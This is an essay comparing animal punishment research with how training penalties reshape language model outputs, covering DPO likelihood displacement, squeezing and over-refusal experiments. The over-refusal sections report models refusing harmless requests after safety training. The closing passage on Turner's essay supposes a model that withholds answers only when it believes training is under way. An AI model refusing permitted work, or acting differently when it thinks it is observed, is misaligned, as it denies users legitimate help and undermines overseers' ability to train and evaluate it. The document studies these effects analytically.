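Why does the punished response decline? Church lists several theories, which differ in what they imply for the rest of the animal's behavior.

| Account | Why the punished response declines | What should happen to other behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppression | The punisher weakens that response | Little, apart from filling the time left over |
| Fear | The animal becomes afraid of the surroundings | Other food-seeking falls, while fleeing and fighting rise |
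| Competing reactions | Reactions to the shock, such as jumping, get in the way | Those reactions increase |
| Avoidance | The animal learns to do something else because this relieves its fear | Some other act increases, early enough to cause the decline |

Edwin Guthrie, who explained punishment by the competing reactions it produces, gave the example of training a dog to jump through a hoop. A smack on the nose makes the dog back away, but a smack on the rear sends it forward through the hoop. On this theory, punishment can make an act more frequent if the animal's reaction to the punishment resembles that act.

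Dunham's timing data count against both theories in which another act displaces the punished one. The punished activity fell quickly, while its replacement took longer to rise, so the replacement can't have caused the fall. In several gerbils, biting the bars also faded while the punished activity stayed low. Estes (1967) makes a related argument in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, noting that animals often need a long time to learn an active response that avoids shock, yet the same shocks can stop a food-rewarded response almost at once.

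Fear is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 1944, William Estes gave rats shocks about every 30 seconds, but never during or just after a lever press. These shocks suppressed pressing about as much as shocks for pressing did, so Estes concluded that punishment works mainly through fear. But in Azrin's experiment with the two-colored key, shocks that depended on pecking suppressed it far more than shocks that did not. Church also cites a study in which rats did not stop pressing when they heard a signal for a 0.28-milliampere shock, although the same shock worked as a punishment for pressing. So punishment can suppress a response without causing enough fear to suppress other behavior.

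By 1967 Estes had revised the theory, proposing that a signal for shock reduces the motivation behind food-seeking and increases the motivation behind escape. This explains the odd finding, discussed by Church, that rats that had learned to run to escape shock sometimes kept running longer if running now brought shock. On this theory, a punisher's effect on an act depends on why the animal performs it. Training penalties in language models don't have this complication, because the update lowers the probability of the penalized output whatever earlier training made it likely.

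Later researchers wrote direct suppression and displacement as formulas for choice. Suppose a pigeon can peck two keys, A and B. They pay R_A and R_B pieces of food per hour, and the shocks on them are as bad as losing P_A and P_B pieces. If punishment subtracts from the value of the punished act, the share of pecks on A is

(R_A − P_A) / ((R_A − P_A) + (R_B − P_B))

If punishment works by making the alternative more attractive, shocks on one key add to the value of the other, and the share is

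(R_A + P_B) / ((R_A + P_B) + (R_B + P_A))

If a bird earns 40 pieces of food from key A and 20 from key B, it gives A 67% of its pecks when there are no shocks. If only pecks at A are shocked, and the shocks count as much as 10 pieces of food, A's share falls to 60% under the subtraction theory and 57% under the displacement theory. B's share rises under both theories, so an increase in the unpunished response doesn't show which is right. Adding the same shocks to both keys gives a clearer test, since A's share would rise to 75% under subtraction but fall to 62.5% under displacement.

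Joseph Farley ran this test with pigeons in 1980. Equal punishment strengthened the birds' preference for the richer key, which supports subtraction. Researchers are still testing this idea, now called the direct-suppression model. For example, *Punishment and dynamic choice* (Fontes, 2025) assessed it with pigeons whose two keys delivered food on changing schedules.

These experiments suggest that punishment suppresses the punished response directly, with some contribution from fear, and that the increase in other responses is more likely a result of this suppression than its cause. This somewhat supports the comparison with language models, where a penalty acts directly on the output without involving fear.

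### When an old response comes back

Punishing one response can increase an unpunished response that earlier training had eliminated. Azevedo (2018) tested this on rats in *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência de uma resposta*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Brasília. In the first phase, the rats earned food with one response. In the second, that response stopped earning food, and the rats learned another that did. In the third, the second response still earned food but also brought punishment.

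The old response often came back, although it still earned nothing. With shocks of 0.6 milliamperes, it returned in three of six rats. In another experiment, Azevedo raised the shock a little each day, from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes, and ran the procedure three times with the same six rats. The old response returned in every rat every time. When the punishment was instead a timeout that lengthened from 5 to 50 seconds over the sessions, the old response returned in only one of six rats.

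Psychologists call this resurgence. It isn't clear whether the daily increase or the stronger final shock made it so reliable, since the experiment with a constant shock had neither. *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence of a previously extinguished target* points out that an old response can also return without punishment, when the newer one starts to earn smaller or less frequent rewards.

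A language model may start out willing to answer harmful requests, and developers then train it to refuse. If it refuses too often, they may penalize some of the refusals. In Azevedo's terms, the harmful answer is the old response and the refusal is the newer one, so penalizing refusals could bring harmful answers back.

Azevedo's rats had only stopped earning food for the old response, whereas developers usually penalize harmful answers. Penalties may not do much to keep those answers from returning. Azevedo cites several earlier experiments in which an old response returned even though experimenters had suppressed it with punishment, and one with a different result.

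### Failing to connect the punisher with the act

Punishment can suppress the intended act only if the learner connects that act with the punishment, and some animals and people don't. In the experiment where rats had two levers and one brought shocks, some rats kept pressing the punished lever even though they feared the cue for shock.

*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* reports an experiment in which people played a computer game, clicking on two planets to earn points. Clicks on one planet had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other were equally likely to bring a different, harmless ship. On average, players came to prefer the safe planet and learned which ship was dangerous. The players who failed to avoid the punished planet had not learned that their clicks brought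 the pirates.

In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 167 people played the game, and the experimenters later told them which planet led to the attacks. One group of players had already learned to avoid that planet, a second started avoiding it once told, and a third kept clicking on it. Varying the delay between a click and the ship did not significantly affect avoidance.

How often punishment came did matter. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* reports that people avoided small, frequent losses more than large, rare ones. Rare losses also made players more likely to be the type that persisted after the explanation.

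A player who fears the pirates but doesn't know what brings them has no reason to prefer one planet over the other, so any caution should affect both. This may be how punishing one action suppresses many others.

Preference training can't assign a penalty to a different answer in this way, because the training algorithm applies each penalty to the answer that received the low score. It can still penalize parts of that answer that didn't cause the low score, since many algorithms apply the same penalty to every token.

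### Recovery after the shocks stop

Estes also studied what happens when punishment ends. In one of the 1944 experiments, rats learned to press a lever for food, and then the food stopped. For the first 40 minutes without food, some of the rats received a shock for every press. All the rats then spent an hour a day with the lever for four days, with neither food nor shocks. The unpunished rats pressed less each day. The punished rats pressed very little at first, but then pressed more. One punished group caught up with the unpunished rats, and another overtook them.

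The group that overtook the unpunished rats had received five hours of food training, compared with their one. The extra training may explain the overshoot, so the result doesn't show that punishment strengthened the response in the long run. Other experiments give better evidence of a temporary overshoot. Church cites pigeons that pecked faster than normal for a while after Azrin stopped giving them mild punishment, and in Dunham's two rats, both the punished and the unpunished activity rose above their earlier levels.

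Estes explained the recovery of lever pressing as fading fear, and tested this with two groups of rats. After ten minutes of punishment, one group spent two hours in the box without the lever, while the other stayed out of the box. Once the lever was back, pressing recovered much faster in the rats that had spent time in the box. With no lever to press, they could not have learned that pressing was safe again, but they could have lost their fear of the box.

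Azrin and William Holz suggested another explanation in 1966. Shocks had come only after the food stopped, so the rats may have learned that shock meant no food. When the shocks ended, that signal was gone, and the rats tried the lever again. Estes had already considered a similar idea. He objected that stronger shocks, being more noticeable, should then produce more recovery, but they produce less.

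Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, used three groups of rats to test the suggestion that shock signals the absence of food. Two groups received shocks from the start, while they were still earning food, so shock could not have signaled its absence. The third group received shocks only once the food stopped. The researchers found some evidence that shock worked as a signal in the third group, but this did not explain the other changes in responding.

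Shock can also signal that food is coming. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that in a typical experiment, a rat feels the shock before it reaches the food, and this pairing can make the shock less unpleasant. In a 1961 experiment by Holz and Azrin, pigeons received shocks only during periods when pecking earned food. Later, when pecking no longer earned food, they pecked much faster with shocks than without them.

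Severe punishment can prevent recovery, as it did in the dogs shocked for eating in a stock. An animal that never tries the act again can't learn that doing so is now safe.

Estes's rats recovered by spending time in the box without being punished. A deployed language model doesn't recover this way, even after answering millions of harmless questions, because its weights are fixed. Only further training can undo the penalty's effect. A user may find a wording that elicits the penalized answer, but this doesn't change the model, and the next user who asks in the original words gets the same behavior as before.

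### Does punishment do wider harm?

The psychologist Murray Sidman argued against punishment in *Coercion and Its Fallout*. He objected that its effect is temporary, that it leads to escape, aggression and attempts to control the punisher in return, and that neutral things associated with a punisher become punishing themselves.

Fontes and Shahan (2021) reviewed the evidence for these claims in *Punishment and its putative fallout*. They considered Sidman's concerns reasonable but found no strong evidence that the problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

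Hunt and Brady found that rats froze less, and showed less suppression outside the signal, when they could avoid the shocks by not pressing. Dunham reports that emotional reactions generally disappear within a few sessions when shock depends on the response. Pigeons also attack other birds when pecking stops producing food, so aggression is not specific to punishment.

There are exceptions. The gerbils punished for shredding bit the bars more and more. Dunham also discusses an experiment in which pairs of rats received 100 shocks per session regardless of what they did, and their fighting increased over ten days. Dunham suspected that fighting had become a kind of avoidance, because the rats fought just after a shock, when the next one was furthest away. If so, aggression can last when the timing of the shocks happens to reward it.

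Evidence from families is much weaker. Church describes a survey of 379 mothers in which children whose parents used a lot of physical punishment had more behavior problems, especially aggression. But difficult children may provoke more punishment, and the survey couldn't separate cause from effect.

Fontes and Shahan conclude that the evidence for broad, lasting harm is weak, which does not show that there is none. They call for more research on side effects and for theories that predict when these effects should occur. The older experiments are of limited help because, as Dunham complained, most recorded only the punished response.

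## Mathematical analysis of how a penalty changes a model's other outputs

Psychologists still lack a theory that predicts when punishing one act will make other acts rarer or more common. The question is easier to answer for language models because training changes the weights by an exact calculation. Researchers can use it to derive, at least approximately, how one penalty affects every other output.

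### The effect of one training step on another prompt

A network first gives every possible token a number called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what a single training step does to these probabilities. If a developer trains a model on prompt x with response y, the log-probabilities of the responses to another prompt, x′, change by about

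−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- G(x, y) is the push that training gives the logits on prompt x. If training is meant to make y more probable, G is the model's current probabilities minus a target of 1 for y and 0 for everything else. For a penalty, G has the opposite sign.
- K(x′, x) determines how much of that push reaches x′. It compares how the logits on the two prompts depend on the weights. If the same weights affect both in the same way, K is large.
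- A(x′) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. Raising every logit by 1 changes nothing.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The formula ignores terms that are negligible when η is small. For responses of more than one token, Ren and Sutherland apply it to each token and treat the text written so far as part of the input. K therefore compares responses as well as prompts, and the same formula covers the penalty's spread to other situations and to other acts.

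K corresponds to similarity in a generalization gradient. Suppose a network represents each prompt with two numbers, one for violent wording and one for harmful intent, and training changes only the network's last layer. K for two prompts is then the sum of the products of their matching numbers. "How do I kill my neighbor?" is (1, 1), so its K with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. "How do I kill a Python process?" is (1, 0), so its K with the neighbor question is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. A penalty on the neighbor question therefore shifts the network's output for the Python question half as much as its output for the neighbor question.

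Suppose the developer also rewards the same kind of direct answer to the Python question, with an update of equal size. The two updates cancel on violent wording, leaving only the penalty on harmful intent. Contrasting examples can therefore narrow the spread of a penalty, as they did for pigeons, even if K doesn't change.

### How kernel similarity differs from an animal's gradient

Kernel similarity, K, depends on the network and its current weights, so it can differ between two models for the same two prompts and can change during training. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. They checked this with a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. The size of K changed a great deal during training, but after an unsettled start, the ranking of which digits affected each other most was fairly stable. The digits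 4 and 9, for example, affected each other strongly.

For language models, the full calculation is too large, so Ren and Sutherland tracked a lower bound on K, which was also relatively stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this stability. If fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their starting values, it behaves like learning with a kernel of this kind. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that K stayed fairly stable during ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, but that a separate stage of contrastive training could be used to lower it.

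A penalty can also either lower or raise the probability of the same response to another prompt. In the example with two features, a prompt described by (−1, 0) has a K of −1 with the penalized prompt, so the penalty makes the response more probable there. Animals also show effects in both directions, called induction and contrast, but psychologists usually explain these by separate processes, whereas here both follow from one formula.

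K also doesn't have to match human judgments of similarity. Ren and Sutherland trained models on one response and measured the change in others. Training on any response written by ChatGPT strongly affected the other ChatGPT responses, however much they differed in meaning. A penalty on one such response might therefore spread to others that share only its style.

Researchers can calculate or estimate K before training, without first measuring the spread it is supposed to predict. This is one clear advantage K has over the maps behind Shepard's law.

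### One penalty among four responses

Even on a single prompt, a penalty changes the probabilities of unpenalized responses. Suppose a model has four possible responses, A to D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. A developer penalizes D with one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits. The step adds each response's probability to its logit and also subtracts 1 from D's logit, so the logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.05 and −0.95.

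Each output's new probability is its old probability times e to the power of the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products for all four outputs. For A, the product is 0.70 × 2.014 = 1.410. The four products add up to 1.726, so A's new probability is 1.410 / 1.726 = 0.817.

| Response | Before | After a penalty on D | If A, B and C shared D's loss in proportion | After a penalty on A instead |
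|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.817 | 0.729 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.208 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.061 |

B and C lose probability although their logits went up, because A's logit went up more. For small steps, an unpenalized response gains probability only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the penalized response's probability. Here that threshold is 0.535 − 0.05 = 0.485, which only A exceeds. If the developer penalizes A instead, the threshold is 0.535 − 0.70 = −0.165, so every other response gains.

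Ren and Sutherland analyze what they call the squeezing effect. They prove that the penalized response always loses probability and that the most likely of the other responses always gains. The effect on the remaining responses depends on the starting probabilities. They tend to lose more when one response is more dominant and the penalized response is rarer. In a simulation with 50 possible outputs, Ren and Sutherland penalized an output with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The most probable output gained, and even outputs that had been fairly likely lost much of their probability.

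A penalty also has no natural stopping point. When training rewards a response, the push shrinks to zero as the response's probability approaches 1, much as learning stops in the Rescorla–Wagner formula once an animal fully expects the outcome. The direct push against a penalized response is 1 minus its probability, so it grows as the response becomes rarer. This push was 0.30 for A and 0.95 for D. A second penalty on D would raise A to 0.903 and leave B at 0.080, less than half its starting probability.

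A single penalty of fixed strength is riskier when applied to a rare answer than to a common one. This goes against the guess, drawn from Terrace's pigeon experiments, that penalizing a common answer disturbs its neighbors more.

### Why a chosen response can lose probability

Direct preference optimization applies a reward and a penalty at the same time. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it minimizes

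loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before DPO. β is a constant, and σ(t) is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times the log of π/π_ref in place of the reward model's score.

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the expression in square brackets. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 10 and that of the rejected response falls by 20, the margin grows by 10. It would grow by the same amount if the chosen response's log-probability rose by 10 and the rejected response's did not change.

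Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition under which the chosen response falls. Let g⁺ be the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and g⁻ the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes in proportion to

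g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

The first term is the direct effect of the reward, and the second is the part of the penalty that spreads from the rejected response. The product g⁺·g⁻ is a form of kernel similarity between the two responses.

If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the chosen response changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by 2 − 5 = −3, so both fall while the margin grows by 2. For a small enough step, the margin can't shrink because its change is the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻, which is never negative.

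Jian and colleagues tracked both terms while training a small Qwen model. The probability of the chosen responses rose slowly at first and then fell, as the condition predicted, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The researchers also asked the model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the answer it was most likely to give. The correct answers became more probable, but so did the omitted answer.

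### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Several groups had already noticed that chosen responses lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. Their prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

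Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lowercase "yes" became more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace the first result to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for denial and the second for plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state along their difference, (−1, 1). Taking the dot product of this difference with each token's vector gives a push of 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The two negative words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other leaves a vector that points toward agreement. Another part of the update raises "No" directly by changing its vector, and the outcome depends on which part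 is larger.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained it with DPO to favor refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so the training mostly favored one refusal over another. The model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

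To find the pairs responsible, they devised the CHES score (for centered hidden embedding similarity). Add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen response to get s⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get s⁻. The score is

s⁺·s⁻ − s⁺·s⁺

This has the same form as the condition from Jian and colleagues with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. When Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs, the probability of the chosen responses fell more for sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause, did not usefully predict the fall.

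Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusals more common than before training, but keeping more than 15% made them less common again. Animals learn more precisely from a close contrast between stimuli, whereas a close contrast between two responses to the same prompt can prevent a model from learning what the training was meant to teach.

### Where the probability went

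Ren and Sutherland studied displacement by analyzing the effect of the penalty. They trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of responses, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. Nearly all of these responses became less probable during DPO, and the lost probability went to the outputs that were already most probable. To measure this shift, they summed the log-probability of the most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

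The two explanations are compatible. When both responses are single tokens on the same prompt, the reward's and penalty's effects on other tokens' logits cancel exactly, so only the chosen token's logit rises and only the rejected token's falls. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain "No" and "Never", and the shared vectors must be involved. Longer responses diverge after a few words. From then on, the penalty acts in a context where no reward offsets it, and squeezing becomes possible.

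A test on one preference pair may not reveal that training can make chosen responses less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied one DPO step to a single pair. The probability of the chosen response rose, as did that of a similar response, while the probability of the rejected response fell and that of an unrelated response barely changed. When they applied one step to a whole dataset, the probability of many chosen responses fell, which they attribute partly to similarities between responses in different pairs.

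### Remedies

If the trouble comes from penalizing responses that are already improbable, raising their probability first should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by training a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

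*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) instead weakens the penalty as the rejected response becomes less probable. In one version, the rejected term of the loss is multiplied by σ(50 × (s − 0.10)), where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The penalty keeps 99% of its strength at s = 0.20, 50% at s = 0.10, and about 2% at s = 0.02.

They compared this with other methods on Pythia-410M. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed DPO-Shift to counter displacement. It adjusts the weight of the rejected response in the same way for every pair. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the implied scores to fixed targets. The table gives average changes in log-probability.

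| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitating both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less probable, but if the response has 100 tokens, each becomes only about 11% less probable on average. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss for a pair that changed by the amounts in the first row would fall from 0.69 to 0.21, so a developer who watched only the loss would think that training had gone well.

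The second row doesn't necessarily contradict Ren and Sutherland's result. Their method left the chosen responses no more likely in this comparison, but the likelihood of unrelated responses fell less, and judges can prefer a model's answers even when the stored chosen responses have become less likely. Also, the developers of the best-performing method ran the comparison, and they used a very small model.

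Research on this problem continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that don't drive both the chosen and rejected responses toward zero probability, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones. DPO makes smaller updates on pairs with these responses, but often not small enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces squeezing by calculating each update at slightly altered logits.

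*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds another penalty on the response the model would have given before DPO by always picking the most likely token. This penalty applies only while the model still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. Compared with plain DPO, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, from 41.8% to 46.4% for a Llama model and from 66.9% to 78.2% for a Gemma model. This might work because, as in the softmax example, penalizing the most likely response raises the probability of all the others. But Sun didn't measure whether the chosen responses kept their probability, and acknowledges that the extra penalty may sometimes penalize an acceptable answer.

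### Penalties on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model is usually penalized for answers it has just written, and these are mostly answers to which it assigns high probability. This case resembles the last column of the softmax table, where the alternatives gain probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result, that when a few outputs share nearly all the probability, most of the probability a penalty removes from one of them goes to the others.

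*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a case where a penalty's effect on other outputs helped. Psychologists would call the "negative reinforcement" in the title punishment. Training that only penalized wrong answers improved the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, for both small and large k. Training that only rewarded right answers improved accuracy on single attempts but made the answers less varied, which hurt performance over many attempts.

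*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that penalties favor outputs that are already probable, so the model stops exploring less common but valid lines of reasoning. Both results can be right, because the effect depends on how probable the penalized output was. Penalizing a common mistake raises the probability of various alternatives, while penalizing a rare mistake, where one continuation already has nearly all the probability, mostly makes that continuation even more probable. Rare mistakes seldom occur and so are seldom penalized, which limits the damage, but it can add up over a long training run.

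Ren and Sutherland's original analysis doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends their framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It also defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

### Doing less of everything

A language model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt must sum to one, so when a penalty makes one response less likely, at least one other must become more likely. Refusals and empty replies count as responses, so the model cannot do less of everything, as a frightened rat can by freezing.

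During squeezing, nearly every output loses probability, which resembles the general suppression that fear produces in animals, but the model's most likely tokens gain probability. Ren and Sutherland saw this increase only when they looked at those tokens. Someone who tracked only the chosen and rejected responses, with or without their rephrasings, could have concluded that every output was becoming less likely.

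Exactly one activity increased in each of Dunham's gerbils, just as only A gained probability after the penalty on D. The gerbils did not simply turn to their next favorite activity, though. Squeezing in a model comes close to that pattern, because the most likely remaining response is the one certain to gain probability.

The formulas for choice between two keys don't describe squeezing either. If punishment only subtracts from the value of one option, and each option's share is proportional to its value, the shares of all the other options rise by the same proportion. In the fourth column of the softmax table, which follows this rule, B rises slightly to 0.208, whereas the softmax cuts it to 0.142.

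The probabilities of a model's replies must sum to one for each prompt separately. If a penalty makes a model less likely to give bomb-making instructions, some other reply to that request must become more likely. The model's replies to chemistry homework need not change, and whether they do depends on K.

### Is a penalty a punishment?

A penalty makes an output less probable, so it largely fits the definition of punishment in terms of its effect. But labeling a response "rejected" does not guarantee that it becomes less probable. If the two vectors in the DPO example are swapped, so that g⁺ is (2, 1) and g⁻ is (1, 0), the chosen response rises by 3 and the rejected one rises by 1, so the label does not act as a penalty.

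Penalties fit Church's preferred definition badly because it requires an aversive event. A pigeon feels the shock, but in ordinary preference training a model doesn't receive its score as input. The training program uses the score to calculate an update and changes the weights. Whether a model feels anything is an open question, but the formula doesn't depend on the answer.

The training signal is also often relative, so the same score can make an answer more or less likely depending on how the other answers scored. A shock's effect on an animal can depend on the alternatives too, but the shock doesn't become a reward when the alternatives are worse.

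Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a related argument about rewards. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training needn't produce such an agent, because reward changes the network without necessarily becoming its goal. By the same reasoning, a penalty can make a model stop giving an answer without giving it any tendency to avoid penalties.

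Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO. These adjust the model's choices directly, without having it predict rewards and plan around them. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that predict the reward of each possible action and pick the best, because they use predicted reward to decide. A language model trained by policy gradients might also come to reason this way if it knows enough about its training and such reasoning raises its scores.

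If a penalty only reshapes the network, its effects should follow kernel similarity and reach harmless prompts that rely on the same weights. If a model instead tries to avoid penalties, its behavior should also depend on whether it expects one. It might withhold an answer when it believes training is under way and give the same answer otherwise, much as Azrin's pigeons stopped pecking when the key was orange and continued when it was blue.

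## Training experiments on refusals that spread to harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones too. Developers call this over-refusal, and several test sets measure it. One of them, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

In most of the experiments in this section, the researchers trained the model to imitate refusals instead of penalizing harmful answers. This training makes refusing more probable and every other reply less probable.

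### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, came closest to measuring a generalization gradient in a language model. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove only the harmful part of harmful requests from a training set. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

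GPT-4o then reworded each request in three steps. The first changed only the wording, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop any number. By the third step, the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

Xue and colleagues trained models to refuse the original harmful requests, then counted how often the models refused the harmless versions. In the first of two methods, a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse almost nothing was trained simply to imitate refusals. In the second, Llama 2, which already refused some harmless requests, was trained on refusals that each followed a few words of compliance. This teaches a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. Some runs used only refusals, and others also included harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

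| Training | Harm removed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method, before training | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Refusals alone | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Refusals and harmless examples | 71.4 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 45.4 |
| Second method, before training | 22.2 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| Refusals alone | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 61.9 |
| Refusals and harmless examples | 66.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 31.7 |

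The models had also learned to refuse in response to the harmless parts of the requests, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. If the harmful part had overshadowed the harmless parts, removing it should have removed most of the refusals.

Similarity to these triggers also helped explain refusals of unrelated requests. Xue and colleagues gave the trained Llama 2 ordinary questions from Koala, a collection of user dialogues. The model's hidden states were closer to those for the triggers on questions it refused than on questions it answered.

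### Does the gradient depend on contrast?

The first method's results look like Honig's with pigeons, whose gradients were flat unless the birds had experienced a safe condition. The curve is almost flat after training on refusals alone but falls by 26 points when the training includes harmless examples.

But refusal rates this close to 100% can hide a gradient, just as pecking rates near zero can. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and didn't report how probable a refusal was.

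The second method's rates are further from the ceiling, and they don't match Honig's pattern. With training on refusals alone, the rate fell from 94.7% to 61.9%, so the model showed a gradient without any contrasting examples. Adding harmless examples lowered the rate by 28 to 30 points at every step and hardly changed the shape of the curve.

Some of that slope existed before training, when Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the closest requests and 3.2% of the most distant ones. The distant requests are also vaguer and may sound less suspicious, so similarity to the training requests isn't the only difference between them and the closest ones. Even so, training raised the refusal rate by 77 points at step 2 and by only 59 at step 3.

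The mixed runs gave refusals only a fifth of the weight in the loss, so refusals may have declined partly because the model was trained less to refuse. Xue and colleagues don't specify which harmless examples these runs used, but the examples were probably general ones, since a model trained to answer the harmless versions themselves would be unlikely to keep refusing 71% of them.

The experiment shows that trained refusals spread less to more distant requests. It doesn't establish that contrast is necessary for this, perhaps because the model's earlier training had already supplied some contrast.

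### Matched and generic harmless examples

Contrasting examples were much more effective when they closely resembled the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless requests made from the refusal triggers with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The table shows the results for the modified Llama 3, trained by plain imitation.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
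|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmful-looking requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

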